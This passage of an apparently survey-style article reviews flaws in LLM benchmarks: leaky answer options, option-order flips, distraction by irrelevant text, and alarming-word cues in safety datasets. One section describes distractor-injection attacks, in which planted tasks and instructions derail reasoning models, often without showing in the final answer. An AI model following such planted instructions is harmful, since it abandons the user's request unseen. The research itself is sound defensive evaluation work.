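The filter worked against most models but not the strongest. The lower four models in the table scored 8 to 27 points above what their preference for certain option letters would earn. The other 14 models that had played no part in the filtering scored within about three points of that baseline. The filter also removed items that nearly every model could often answer without seeing the question. On a sample of the rejected items, 11 of 12 models scored between 52% and 79%, where chance is 25%.

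Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the failure, although the exam had been public since 2024. Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost word for word in 8.6% of cases. It was no more likely to answer those questions correctly from the options alone than the other questions. Knowledge of the law is a likelier explanation. In one question about what children under 14 may do, the right option says "minor everyday transactions" and a wrong one says "various everyday transactions". Anyone who knows Ukraine's civil code can recognise the first as the legal phrase. A stronger model can therefore find answers that a weaker one misses, so filtering questions with current models may leave some that later models can answer from the options alone. Designers would have to repeat the options-only test for each new model and publish the result beside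 its ordinary score.

Filtering with several models, as Ovcharov recommends, removes more leaks but also discards more questions. Asadi and colleagues removed every MMMU-Pro question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of 1,730. Many of these removals were probably unnecessary, because if three models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, of them, even in a dataset with no bias. The remaining questions are also suitable only for comparing those three models.

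Comparing a filter with random removal shows whether the filter does more than shrink the test. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. For a model trained on similar questions, the score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and the score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 points to 16.7, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4.

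Rewriting the wrong options is also difficult. Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's options-only score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. This removed most of the advantage, though Ovcharov considers the new set just as exploitable because an attacker could avoid whatever the model picks. With that strategy, choosing at random among the other three options would be right only about 28% of the time. For MMLU-Pro, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues estimate that rewriting the options raised the share of questions with more than one correct option from 10% to 22%. For example, one question has the answer "zero" and a supposedly wrong option that reads "does not change".

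Designers can also change the format so that the options reveal less. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* pools the options of several questions, so a model has to work out which answer belongs to which question. On reading comprehension, this lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 96.3% to 92.9% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 89.5% to 63.7%. LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, lists several statements in each question and offers options such as "i and iii", which mean nothing on their own. On LEXam's four-option questions, GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% with the full question and 22.8% with only the options.

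## Multiple-choice answers that change with the order of the options

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question can depend on the order of the options, even when they contain no clues to the correct answer. Lu and colleagues (2022) had studied a related problem, the order of the worked examples in a prompt, in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and found large changes in performance. They suspected that a model's preference for certain positions matters most when it is unsure between its leading choices. Zheng and colleagues (2024) attributed much of the problem to the letters that label the options, because models tended to favour some letters regardless of the content of the options.

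In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) varied the order of the options and their letters separately. PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to order than to letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. The researchers also swapped the text of the options in Winogrande, a set of two-option questions, but left the letters in place. The smallest Llama 2 model then changed its answer to every question, which means it chose the same letter before and after each swap.

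Order sensitivity can also look like social bias. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o mini about a son who builds Lego castles and a daughter who designs Lego gardens, and asked which was smarter. The model chose whichever child came first. One pair of answers is weak evidence, but a tester who had tried only one order might have reported that the model was sexist.

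### Asking once per rotation

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) give each question to a model once per rotation of its options, so that every option appears once under every letter. The table shows the four rotations of a school science question about which type of energy a radiator gives off.

| Rotation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | heat | light | solar | electrical |
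| Second | electrical | heat | light | solar |
| Third | solar | electrical | heat | light |
| Fourth | light | solar | electrical | heat |

Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A all four times. It was right in the original order and wrong in the other three, so it would have received full marks for this question on an ordinary test.

A question flips if the model chooses different content in at least one rotation, and the flip rate is the share of questions that flip. The radiator question flips for Phi-3-mini because the A it chose stood for four different answers. Positional skew measures how unevenly a model spreads its answers across the letters on questions that flip. It is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of those answers. With four options, the skew is zero if each letter gets a quarter of the answers and about 0.43 if one letter gets them all. Both measures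 can be computed without an answer key.

### Two behaviours behind one bias score

Researchers often measure bias by how unevenly a model uses the letters across all its answers. Ok and colleagues take the standard deviation of the letters' shares and prove that it equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. For four options, the proof has four steps:

1. If a model chooses the same content in every rotation, it gives the answers A, B, C and D once each. Questions that don't flip therefore give each letter exactly a quarter of their answers, whether the model is right or wrong.
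2. Let *F* be the flip rate and *g* a letter's share of the answers to flipping questions. That letter's share of all answers is *f* = (1 − *F*) × ¼ + *F* × *g*.
3. Subtracting ¼ from both sides gives *f* − ¼ = *F* × (*g* − ¼).
4. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference from ¼. Each difference for all answers is *F* times the difference for flipping questions, so the standard deviation is also *F* times as large.

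*bias score = flip rate × positional skew*

With *K* options, 1/*K* replaces ¼. The equation holds for any model if every option appears equally often in every position, but it doesn't explain why a model changes its answer when the options are reordered.

The table shows two imaginary models with the same bias score.

| | Flip rate | Positional skew | Bias score | A/B/C/D on flipping questions | A/B/C/D on all questions |
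|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 30/30/20/20% | 27/27/23/23% |
| Second model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 45/45/5/5% | 27/27/23/23% |

The two models behave differently, although they look alike in the last column. In a test of 1,000 questions, the first model changes its answer to 400, with only a mild preference for A and B. The second changes its answer to just 100, but 90% of its answers to those questions are A or B. Correcting for a preference for certain letters might help the second model a good deal, but it would not fix most of the first model's changes.

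### Accuracy and uncertainty

Accuracy limits how often a model can flip, because two different answers to the same question can't both be right. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions in all four rotations and is right 95% of the time. It has given 400 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Each flipping question accounts for at least one wrong answer, so no more than 20 questions can flip. In general,

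*flip rate ≤ number of options × (1 − accuracy)*

where accuracy is the average over all rotations. For four-option questions, the limit has no effect once accuracy falls to 75% or below.

Ok and colleagues tested 41 checkpoints (released versions) of open-weight models on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. Models that were more accurate on a benchmark flipped less (rank correlation −0.95, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation between accuracy and positional skew was only −0.33. On four-option tests where accuracy was too low for the arithmetic limit to apply, the correlation between accuracy and flipping was still −0.88, so the limit doesn't fully explain the link. On two-option tests, the limit alone could explain it.

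Models mostly flipped on questions where their two leading options were close in probability. In a typical case, a randomly chosen flipping question had a smaller gap between those two probabilities than a randomly chosen stable question about 85% of the time. The figure was 76% among questions that a model got wrong in every rotation, so the gap doesn't just reflect which questions the model gets right. This fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's suspicion about uncertainty but doesn't prove that uncertainty causes the flips.

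Positional skew reflected the model's general preference for certain letters. The researchers estimated this preference from 5% of the questions. In the other 95%, the answers that changed with the order of the options tended towards the same letters.

Four rotations don't catch every flip, so an answer that looks stable may still change in an untested order. On a smaller set of tests that used all 24 possible orders of four options, the average flip rate was 47%, compared with 38% for the rotations alone.

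### Correcting for letters and combining orders

One fix, prior correction, estimates how much a model favours each option letter regardless of content, then divides the letter's probability by that estimate. Zheng and colleagues' version, PriDe, makes the estimate from a small sample of questions, each asked with its options in several orders.

Another repair, aggregation, combines a model's answers from different option orders. Ok and colleagues use a method from Wei and colleagues that gives the model the options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the highest product. For example, if one option has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 (a product of 0.18) and another has 0.4 and 0.5 (a product of 0.20), the method picks the second.

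The table shows results on benchmarks with at least three options per question. The accuracy range is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy when testers put every correct answer under the same letter, trying each letter in turn. Two models change rank if one is more accurate than the other in some rotations and less accurate in others.

| Method | Flip rate | Positional skew | Accuracy range | Pairs that change rank | Accuracy | Questions wrong in the same way every time |
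|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and its reverse | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then order and its reverse | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

(The changes in flip rate and skew are geometric means, which average proportional changes.)

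PriDe and aggregation reduced the accuracy range by similar amounts in different ways. PriDe moved flipping answers away from the favoured letters but hardly changed how many questions flipped, because 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. With aggregation, 15.9% stopped and only 0.9% started. The drop in flipping probably explains why only aggregation made the model ranking more stable. Two models can swap ranks only if the accuracy of at least one changes with the order, and a model's accuracy can't differ between two rotations by more than its flip rate.

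Reversing the order of the options cancels only some of a model's preferences for letters. An option under A moves to D, and one under B moves to C. If a model favours early letters over late ones, each option benefits once and loses once. But if the model favours the middle letters, an option that starts under B benefits both times. On four-option tests, about half of a typical model's preference remained after the reversal.

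Aggregation can also make a wrong answer stable. The share of questions that a model always got wrong in the same way rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. Of the questions that stopped flipping, 39% settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that option more often than any other, so combining the orders made an existing mistake consistent. For some of these questions, accuracy did not fall, because the model had previously switched between wrong options without ever choosing the right one.

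A majority vote over a fixed set of orders always returns the same option for a given question, so its flip rate is zero even if every answer is wrong. Anyone who treats consistency as a sign of reliability would trust those wrong answers more after the vote was added. For this reason, Ok and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy alongside flip rate and skew.

### Flips and random variation in newer models

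These results come from open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters. The researchers took each model's answer to be the option letter with the highest probability as the first token (the first word or piece of a word), so the models had no chance to reason. The same order always produced the same answer, so every flip was due to the change of order.

Commercial chatbots are less consistent, so Ok and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a set of MMLU questions with the options in all four rotations, then repeated the original order. The flip rate tends to be higher than the figures in the last two columns of the table because it compares four answers rather than pairs.

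| Model | Flip rate | Answers changed when the same order was repeated | Answers changed in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated unchanged. Without the repeated questions, a tester might have attributed every changed answer to order. GPT-6 Luna showed no detectable preference for any letter here, but *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports a strong position bias in the same model on an image-location task, so a model that shows no bias on one task may still show it on another.

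Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, using 1,700 difficult questions with 4 to 32 options each. Six current language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered each question with its options in eight orders, and eight times with them in the original order. Each label moved with its option, so this test would not detect a preference for particular letters.

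Changing the order raised the share of questions with inconsistent answers by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points. Even with the order fixed, GPT-6.1 Sol was inconsistent on 18% of questions. When the researchers reversed the options, it changed 170 answers, but its accuracy barely moved because it lost 56 correct answers and gained 62. The other 52 changes were from one wrong option to another.

Order mattered much more for Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities directly to the options it receives. Reordering the options raised its share of inconsistent answers by about 26 percentage points. Twelve models built to behave like Jev chose the same option in all eight repeats on 92–100% of questions, but when the order varied, they lost 23–64% of their initially correct answers. Like the models in the first-token tests, they choose by comparing the options' probabilities without writing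 out their reasoning. The first-token results may therefore be a better guide to such systems than to chatbots that reason first, although differences in training could also explain the contrast.

High accuracy can also hide order sensitivity. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the options in 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Six of the larger reasoning models switched between right and wrong answers on 0.5–6.2% of questions, compared with 25–30% for two small models. But GPT-5, which switched least, scored about 99% in both orders, so it could have switched on at most about 2.5% of questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a study in which Tamba tried every option order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

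Choices with no right answer avoid this ceiling. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. With reasoning switched off, swapping the two options reversed 18.8% of GPT-5.6 Terra's clear choices and 46.2% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Yazan did not repeat the questions in the same order, so some of these reversals may be random. Still, the rates are high enough to be a concern whenever a model chooses between two options, including when it judges which of two responses is safer.

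### Reasoning and written answers

Letting a model reason before it answers often, but not always, reduces the effect of option order. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put every correct answer in MMLU under A, then under B, C and D, and measured the range in accuracy across the four positions. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the range from 15.3 points to 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, and from 8.1 to 1.5 for the much larger DeepSeek-V4. GPT-5.2's range stayed at 3.6 points. When the prompt also included five worked examples, asking GPT-5.2 to reason increased its range from 2.2 points to 8.1. On a Chinese version of the test, its range was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning.

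Li and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length are "nearly immune to position bias", but they tested only two such models on multiple-choice questions. Both were from DeepSeek, and one had little bias to begin with. By contrast, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that when four small open-weight models made choices based on preference, reasoning increased position bias in three and reversed its direction in the fourth.

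Another approach is to have the model write an answer before it sees the options. Hanna and Feng (2026) did this with four models in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, then had a language model match each written answer to an option. On MMLU, GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate fell from 20.3% to 12.6% with no significant change in accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate fell from 54.7% to about 49.5%. Qwen2.5 7B flipped about as often as before and lost 5.8 points of accuracy. The method reduced flipping less consistently on ARC, a set of school science questions, than on MMLU.

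Some flips remained because the matching model still saw the options in a particular order. Hanna and Feng also tried a program that matched answers to options by wording and meaning, regardless of order. This guaranteed a flip rate of zero, but accuracy fell sharply, partly because the program could not match many written answers to any option. Chandak and colleagues' answer matching avoids both problems by showing the matching model only the correct option.

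Removing the options doesn't remove every effect of order, since a prompt may contain other material that a tester can rearrange. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) changes the order of documents or pieces of evidence and measures the flip rate for short written answers. Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to five different positions. In English, accuracy varied by 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2.

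## Correct answers lost to irrelevant text

In Li and colleagues' test, 19 of the 20 documents were irrelevant. Researchers measure distractibility by comparing a model's answers with and without irrelevant text. Real prompts often contain it, because chatbots and agents collect search results, files and old messages as they work.

### One extra sentence in a maths problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares the age of Claire's father twenty years ago with Jessica's age, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

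The researchers started with 100 problems, used templates to make 58,052 versions with an irrelevant sentence added, and tested a sample of 4,000. When prompted to reason step by step, Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when the sentence was about something else, such as a person's shoe size.

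Codex solved only 6% of the problems no matter which irrelevant sentence was added. This figure is less bad than it sounds, because the sample contained about 40 versions of each problem and Codex had to solve all of them. A model that solved 98% of versions, with independent errors, would solve all 40 versions of only about 45% of problems.

The fall from 95% may also be partly due to how the problems were chosen. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. On the wider set they came from, the same prompt solved 60.3%. A model that only just solves a problem may fail after any change to the text, and a starting score of 95% leaves almost no room for an added sentence to raise it. The gap in scores between on-topic and off-topic sentences is better evidence of distraction, since both kinds were added to the same problems.

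Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later varied the amount of irrelevant text in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* They generated arithmetic problems from networks of quantities, which let them add any number of irrelevant ones. On five-step problems, going from one irrelevant quantity to fifteen cut the share of solutions with every step correct from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Final-answer accuracy fell less.

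### NoisyBench and its score

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, moved beyond arithmetic. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, takes 2,766 questions from eleven existing datasets and gives each one to a model four times, once alone and once after each of three kinds of distractor:

- 100 random documents;
- 20 unrelated conversations between users and a chatbot;
- near-matches, which resemble the material that the question calls for but don't help to answer it.

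Most of these additions run to more than 12,000 tokens. The retrieval datasets already had near-matches, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the other additions. A language model then checked that the new texts neither changed nor revealed the right answer. If the checker missed a text that changed the answer, NoisyBench would count a sound response as a failure.

The table shows ordinary averages of the scores of all seven models.

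| Type of task | No distractor | Random documents | Unrelated chats | Near-matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (finding answers in supplied documents) | 69 | 62 | 62 | 40 |
| Reasoning (logic, mathematics, science) | 63 | 53 | 55 | 50 |
| Tool use (handling requests for a shop or an airline) | 51 | 41 | 35 | 29 |

Near-matches lowered scores the most in every row, especially in retrieval, where the model has to pick the right passage from among similar ones. These scores are averages, and the drops varied widely between datasets. With near-matches, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 70.2 to 35.2 on a set of logic puzzles but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on a mathematics competition, where the distractors were much shorter.

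Lee and colleagues also gave models a retriever and a calculator. These tools helped when the prompt was clean, but when it contained distractors, the models did worse with the tools than without them. The researchers think agents with tools trust the prompt's contents too readily and carry early mistakes into later steps.

The paper describes drops of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. That figure belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model, and it depends heavily on how Lee and colleagues combine the eleven scores (three of which measure alignment, not ability). They use the harmonic mean:

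*harmonic mean = number of scores / (1/first score + 1/second score + …)*

A low score reduces the harmonic mean much more than the ordinary mean. Scores of 80 and 20 have an ordinary mean of 50 and a harmonic mean of 32. If the 20 drops to 1, the ordinary mean falls to 40.5 and the harmonic mean falls to about 2.

With near-matches, the small model's score on the shop tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. This one result accounts for most of the 80.6% drop in the harmonic mean of its eleven scores, from 32.4 to 6.3. The ordinary mean of the same scores fell by 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmonic mean fell by 38% and its ordinary mean by 29%, which is still a serious loss.

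### Steady averages and changing answers

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) reached a seemingly conflicting conclusion in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They put 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words (random strings of letters) in front of questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any of them, and GPT-5.4's by no more than 2.1. But the models' answers to individual questions changed much more, some for the worse and some for the better.

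To measure this, the researchers had each model answer every question 20 times without the pseudo-words and 20 times with them, using ten different sets of pseudo-words twice each. The change for a question is the share of correct answers with the pseudo-words minus the share without. They then calculated two measures:

- *Instability* is the average size of the change, ignoring whether it is up or down.
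- *Worst-tail degradation* is the average fall among the tenth of questions that fell the most.

Suppose the changes on four questions are +0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0. The average change is zero, so accuracy looks steady, but the instability is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. A tenth of four questions rounds up to one, so the worst-tail degradation is 0.5.

Both measures would be above zero even if the pseudo-words had no effect. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two batches of 20 answers will differ by about 13 points on average through luck. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of each measure was luck by drawing both batches at random from the answers given *without* pseudo-words. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average result. On MMLU-Pro, this correction lowered GPT-5.4's instability from 6.7 points to 4.6 and its worst-tail degradation from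 36.8 to 26.2. As a separate check, they picked the worst questions using half of the answers and measured the fall on the other half, which gave a worst-tail degradation of 29.0.

The table shows corrected results for five of the eight models on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points. The models did little or no reasoning before they answered.

| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
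|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's net change of 0.2 points combines about 2.5 points of gains with 2.3 points of losses. GPT-5.4's losses of about 3.4 points outweighed its gains of about 1.3. Averages shifted more on some benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA, a set of science questions.

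A benchmark designer can't fix this by removing a few fragile questions, because different questions were fragile for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was zero. Chance doesn't explain this lack of correlation, because the changes in one half of a model's answers predicted those in the other half fairly well (an average correlation of 0.73). Models changed more on questions where they were already unsure, as they did when Ok and colleagues reordered the options. But a model's uncertainty didn't predict whether the pseudo-words would help or hurt.

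### Why the two studies differ

The two studies share one model, gpt-oss-120b, and one dataset, GPQA. With that model and dataset, random documents lowered the score by 2.9 points in NoisyBench, and pseudo-words lowered it by 2.1 points in the other study. Lee and colleagues had the model reason at high effort, while Zhang and colleagues had it reason at low effort. Still, most of the disagreement between the studies disappears when the model and questions are the same and the added text is plainly unrelated.

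Unrelated chats lowered the same NoisyBench score by 12.3 points, so the kind of text matters. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with web pages, random tokens and earlier rounds of questions and answers. The earlier rounds caused the most instability, perhaps because they looked most like the task.

Resemblance matters even more when the model has to find something in the prompt. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model could find a number stated in one sentence. Accuracy stayed at 100% with as many as 100 distractors about a different kind of code, but fell close to zero when the distractors repeated the right sentence with a different number. When one of fifty distractors was like this, accuracy fell by about a third, and with two it fell by about two-thirds. But if two sentences differ only in the number,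 it's hard to see how a careful reader could tell which is right. Guessing among the right sentence and two altered copies would also give a score of one-third. This is closer to contradictory evidence than to irrelevant text, and some of NoisyBench's near-matches may have the same problem.

The tasks differ too. Zhang and colleagues used questions that make sense on their own, so the model could safely skip everything before them. NoisyBench's retrieval tasks require the model to find the answer within the clutter, and its tool tasks take many steps, any of which can go wrong.

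NoisyBench's models are older, and the weakest models' scores fell the most. Adding random documents lowered Qwen3-4B's score on GPQA from 66.7 to 39.9. But size and training for reasoning are poor predictors of how much irrelevant text will lower a model's accuracy. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models had to make a four-step deduction from a list of rules that included irrelevant ones. Qwen3.5-9B was still right every time with 128 irrelevant rules, while the accuracy of the larger DeepSeek-R1 14B, which its developers had trained to reason, fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules.

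The harmonic mean makes NoisyBench's drops look larger, but another part of its scoring can hide them. On most of its datasets, a question counts as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds (eight, unless the original benchmark used another number). If distractors reduced a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 90% to 50%, it would still succeed at least once in eight independent attempts 99.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues would record a loss of 40 points, while NoisyBench would show almost no loss. NoisyBench can therefore miss many of the changes that make up instability, and where it does show a large drop, the model has probably stopped finding the right answer almost entirely.

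### Whether more reasoning helps

Lee and colleagues also report that reasoning for longer makes distraction worse. They had models answer each question five times with near-matches in the prompt, then sorted the answers by length. The longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark they tested. But the researchers didn't control the length, so a model's confusion may have caused its longer answers, in which case cutting them short would not help.

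Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning directly and found that moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 points to 6.4 on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA, where a model that doesn't know a fact can't work it out. Going from medium to high effort did not reduce worst-tail degradation in GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

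This is better evidence about the effect of reasoning, but it applies to meaningless text. Near-matches may be different because they give the model something plausible to reason about. Lee and colleagues found that the more a distractor resembled the question, the more the models wrote and the less accurate they were, but with pseudo-words, gpt-oss-120b at high effort wrote about a fifth less than usual. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) also controlled the amount of reasoning, using simple counting problems with distractors from unrelated fields, such as remarks about cognitive biases. Accuracy stayed close to perfect however long the models reasoned.

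A little reasoning therefore seems to protect against obviously irrelevant text. It doesn't solve the problem of near-matches, since every model in NoisyBench's main results reasoned before answering and still lost accuracy.

### Distractors planted by an attacker

An attacker can choose irrelevant text to cause a particular failure, rather than at random, and can include instructions in it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, planted unrelated tasks in prompts, with instructions to put those tasks ahead of the user's request.

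DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a corrected sample of MMLU, fell from 89.2% to below 1% with every kind of planted task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%. Simple sums were often as disruptive as competition problems. Planted instructions with no task attached also took DeepSeek-R1 below 1%, so on this test, following the instructions probably did the model more harm than working on another problem. These are old models, and the results are weak evidence of how newer ones would respond.

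The researchers also used a language model to classify responses in which an attack had worked. In 75% of those from DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning followed the planted task but the final answer did not mention it, so a user who saw only the answer would have seen no sign of the attack.

To measure how often ordinary clutter spoils an answer, a tester has to sample the kinds of clutter found in users' real prompts, which tests with planted distractors don't do. NoisyBench's near-matches fall between planted and ordinary text. They contain no hostile instructions, but many were generated from a prompt for a document that "makes the problem harder". The resulting drops in accuracy therefore reflect a difficult case rather than typical use.

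### The attention heads involved

Researchers have begun to trace how irrelevant text affects a model internally. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". Adding "Computers are useful" before this prompt lowered the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1. The model converts these scores into probabilities, and a drop of 1.1 cuts a word's odds to about a third relative to any word whose score stays the same. Adding a sentence about the capital of France instead raised the score for "Berlin" by 1.8. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) had likewise found that related text can help a model even if it doesn't contain the answer.

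Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. For each head, they measured how much attention it gave to the irrelevant text and how far its support for the right answer fell. They multiplied the two measurements and called the highest-scoring heads "intrusion heads".

When irrelevant text was present, these heads promoted words connected with it, such as "computers", and passed on less support for the right answer, "Berlin", from the words of the question. This loss of support caused most of the fall in the score for "Berlin". The irrelevant sentence did almost nothing to lower that score directly.

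A head's attention weights always add up to one, so blocking irrelevant text increases the weight on everything else. If a head gives 30% of its attention to irrelevant text, blocking that text multiplies the other weights by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. As a possible repair, the researchers chose about ten heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, and stopped them from attending to the added text. They left out heads that the model also uses to find helpful information.

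This recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors across four tasks, including the arithmetic problems of Shi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. Blocking twenty heads, some of which also retrieve useful information, recovered only 30.5%. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at the last word with its state from a run without the distractor. This recovered 97.6%, but anyone who can run the prompt without the distractor can use the answer from that run.

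The repair works only if someone marks which part of the prompt is context. Kukreja and colleagues tested it on four base models with about 7 billion parameters, not on large chatbots. Because they selected heads whose support for the right answer falls, their account can't explain why irrelevant text sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, which Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also observed.

### Prompting and training against distraction

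In 2023, Shi and colleagues found that telling Codex it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%. Lee and colleagues tried a prompt designed for long inputs, but it usually made little difference or lowered the score.

They then trained three models on a new set of questions with distractors. The table shows harmonic-mean scores on NoisyBench with near-matches.

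| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Imitating good answers | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for a correct answer and for finding the useful passage | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Training both Qwen models to imitate good answers made them worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting earlier skills. Rewarding them for finding the useful passage worked best, but only by about two points over rewarding correct answers alone. One larger gain in the paper seems to be an error. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the paper reports that this training raised the average from 35.7 to 55.5, a 55% gain. But the eleven scores in that row have a harmonic mean of 44.7, which would make the gain 25%.

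Yang and colleagues had better results from training on examples with many distractors, which made models more robust even on problems unlike those in training. But their task was narrower. They trained and tested on arithmetic problems from one generator, which supplied a correct solution to each, whereas Lee and colleagues tested on eleven datasets they had not trained on. Lee and colleagues also cut off their imitation examples at 8,192 tokens, while most of NoisyBench's distractors are longer than 12,000.

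Training also helped against planted tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Redux under attack from about 4.5% to 57.8%, compared with 84.0% without an attack. Nearly all of the gain came from imitating good answers, the method that failed in two of the three NoisyBench models. But the training examples used the same five kinds of planted task as the test, so the gain, like that from McCoy and colleagues' extra training, may not carry over to new kinds.

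Training for other purposes can make a model less stable. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang compared two open-weight models before and after the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Worst-tail degradation on MMLU rose from 13.7 to 21.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and from 24.5 to 40.7 for Gemma 4 12B. Gemma's accuracy without irrelevant text also rose, from 58.5% to 78.5%, so it had more correct answers to lose. Qwen's rose by only 1.3 points, so that explanation is less likely for Qwen.

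## Word cues in safety data and the refusals learned from them

Harmful requests in safety datasets tend to contain alarming words, so training can teach a model to react to those words instead of working out what the user wants. The model can often still refuse correctly, so a safety test with the same wording won't reveal this dataset bias. Exam benchmarks have similar biases.

### Alarming words in AdvBench and HarmBench

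In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) looked for such words in AdvBench and in 200 text-only requests from HarmBench. They pooled the two sets, removed common words and instructions such as "write", and listed the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. The lists contained many "triggering cues". Some, such as "steal", are alarming in themselves, while others, such as "step-by-step instructions" or "without getting caught", are alarming only beside a harmful request.

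These lists show which phrases dominate, but not what share of the requests contain them. Golchin and Wetter measured repetition more exactly, using a language model to score how similar each pair of requests was, with 1 meaning identical. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests had a near-copy in the set. At 0.85, about 89% did, compared with 16% of HarmBench's requests and just over 6% of a set of school maths problems the same size as AdvBench.

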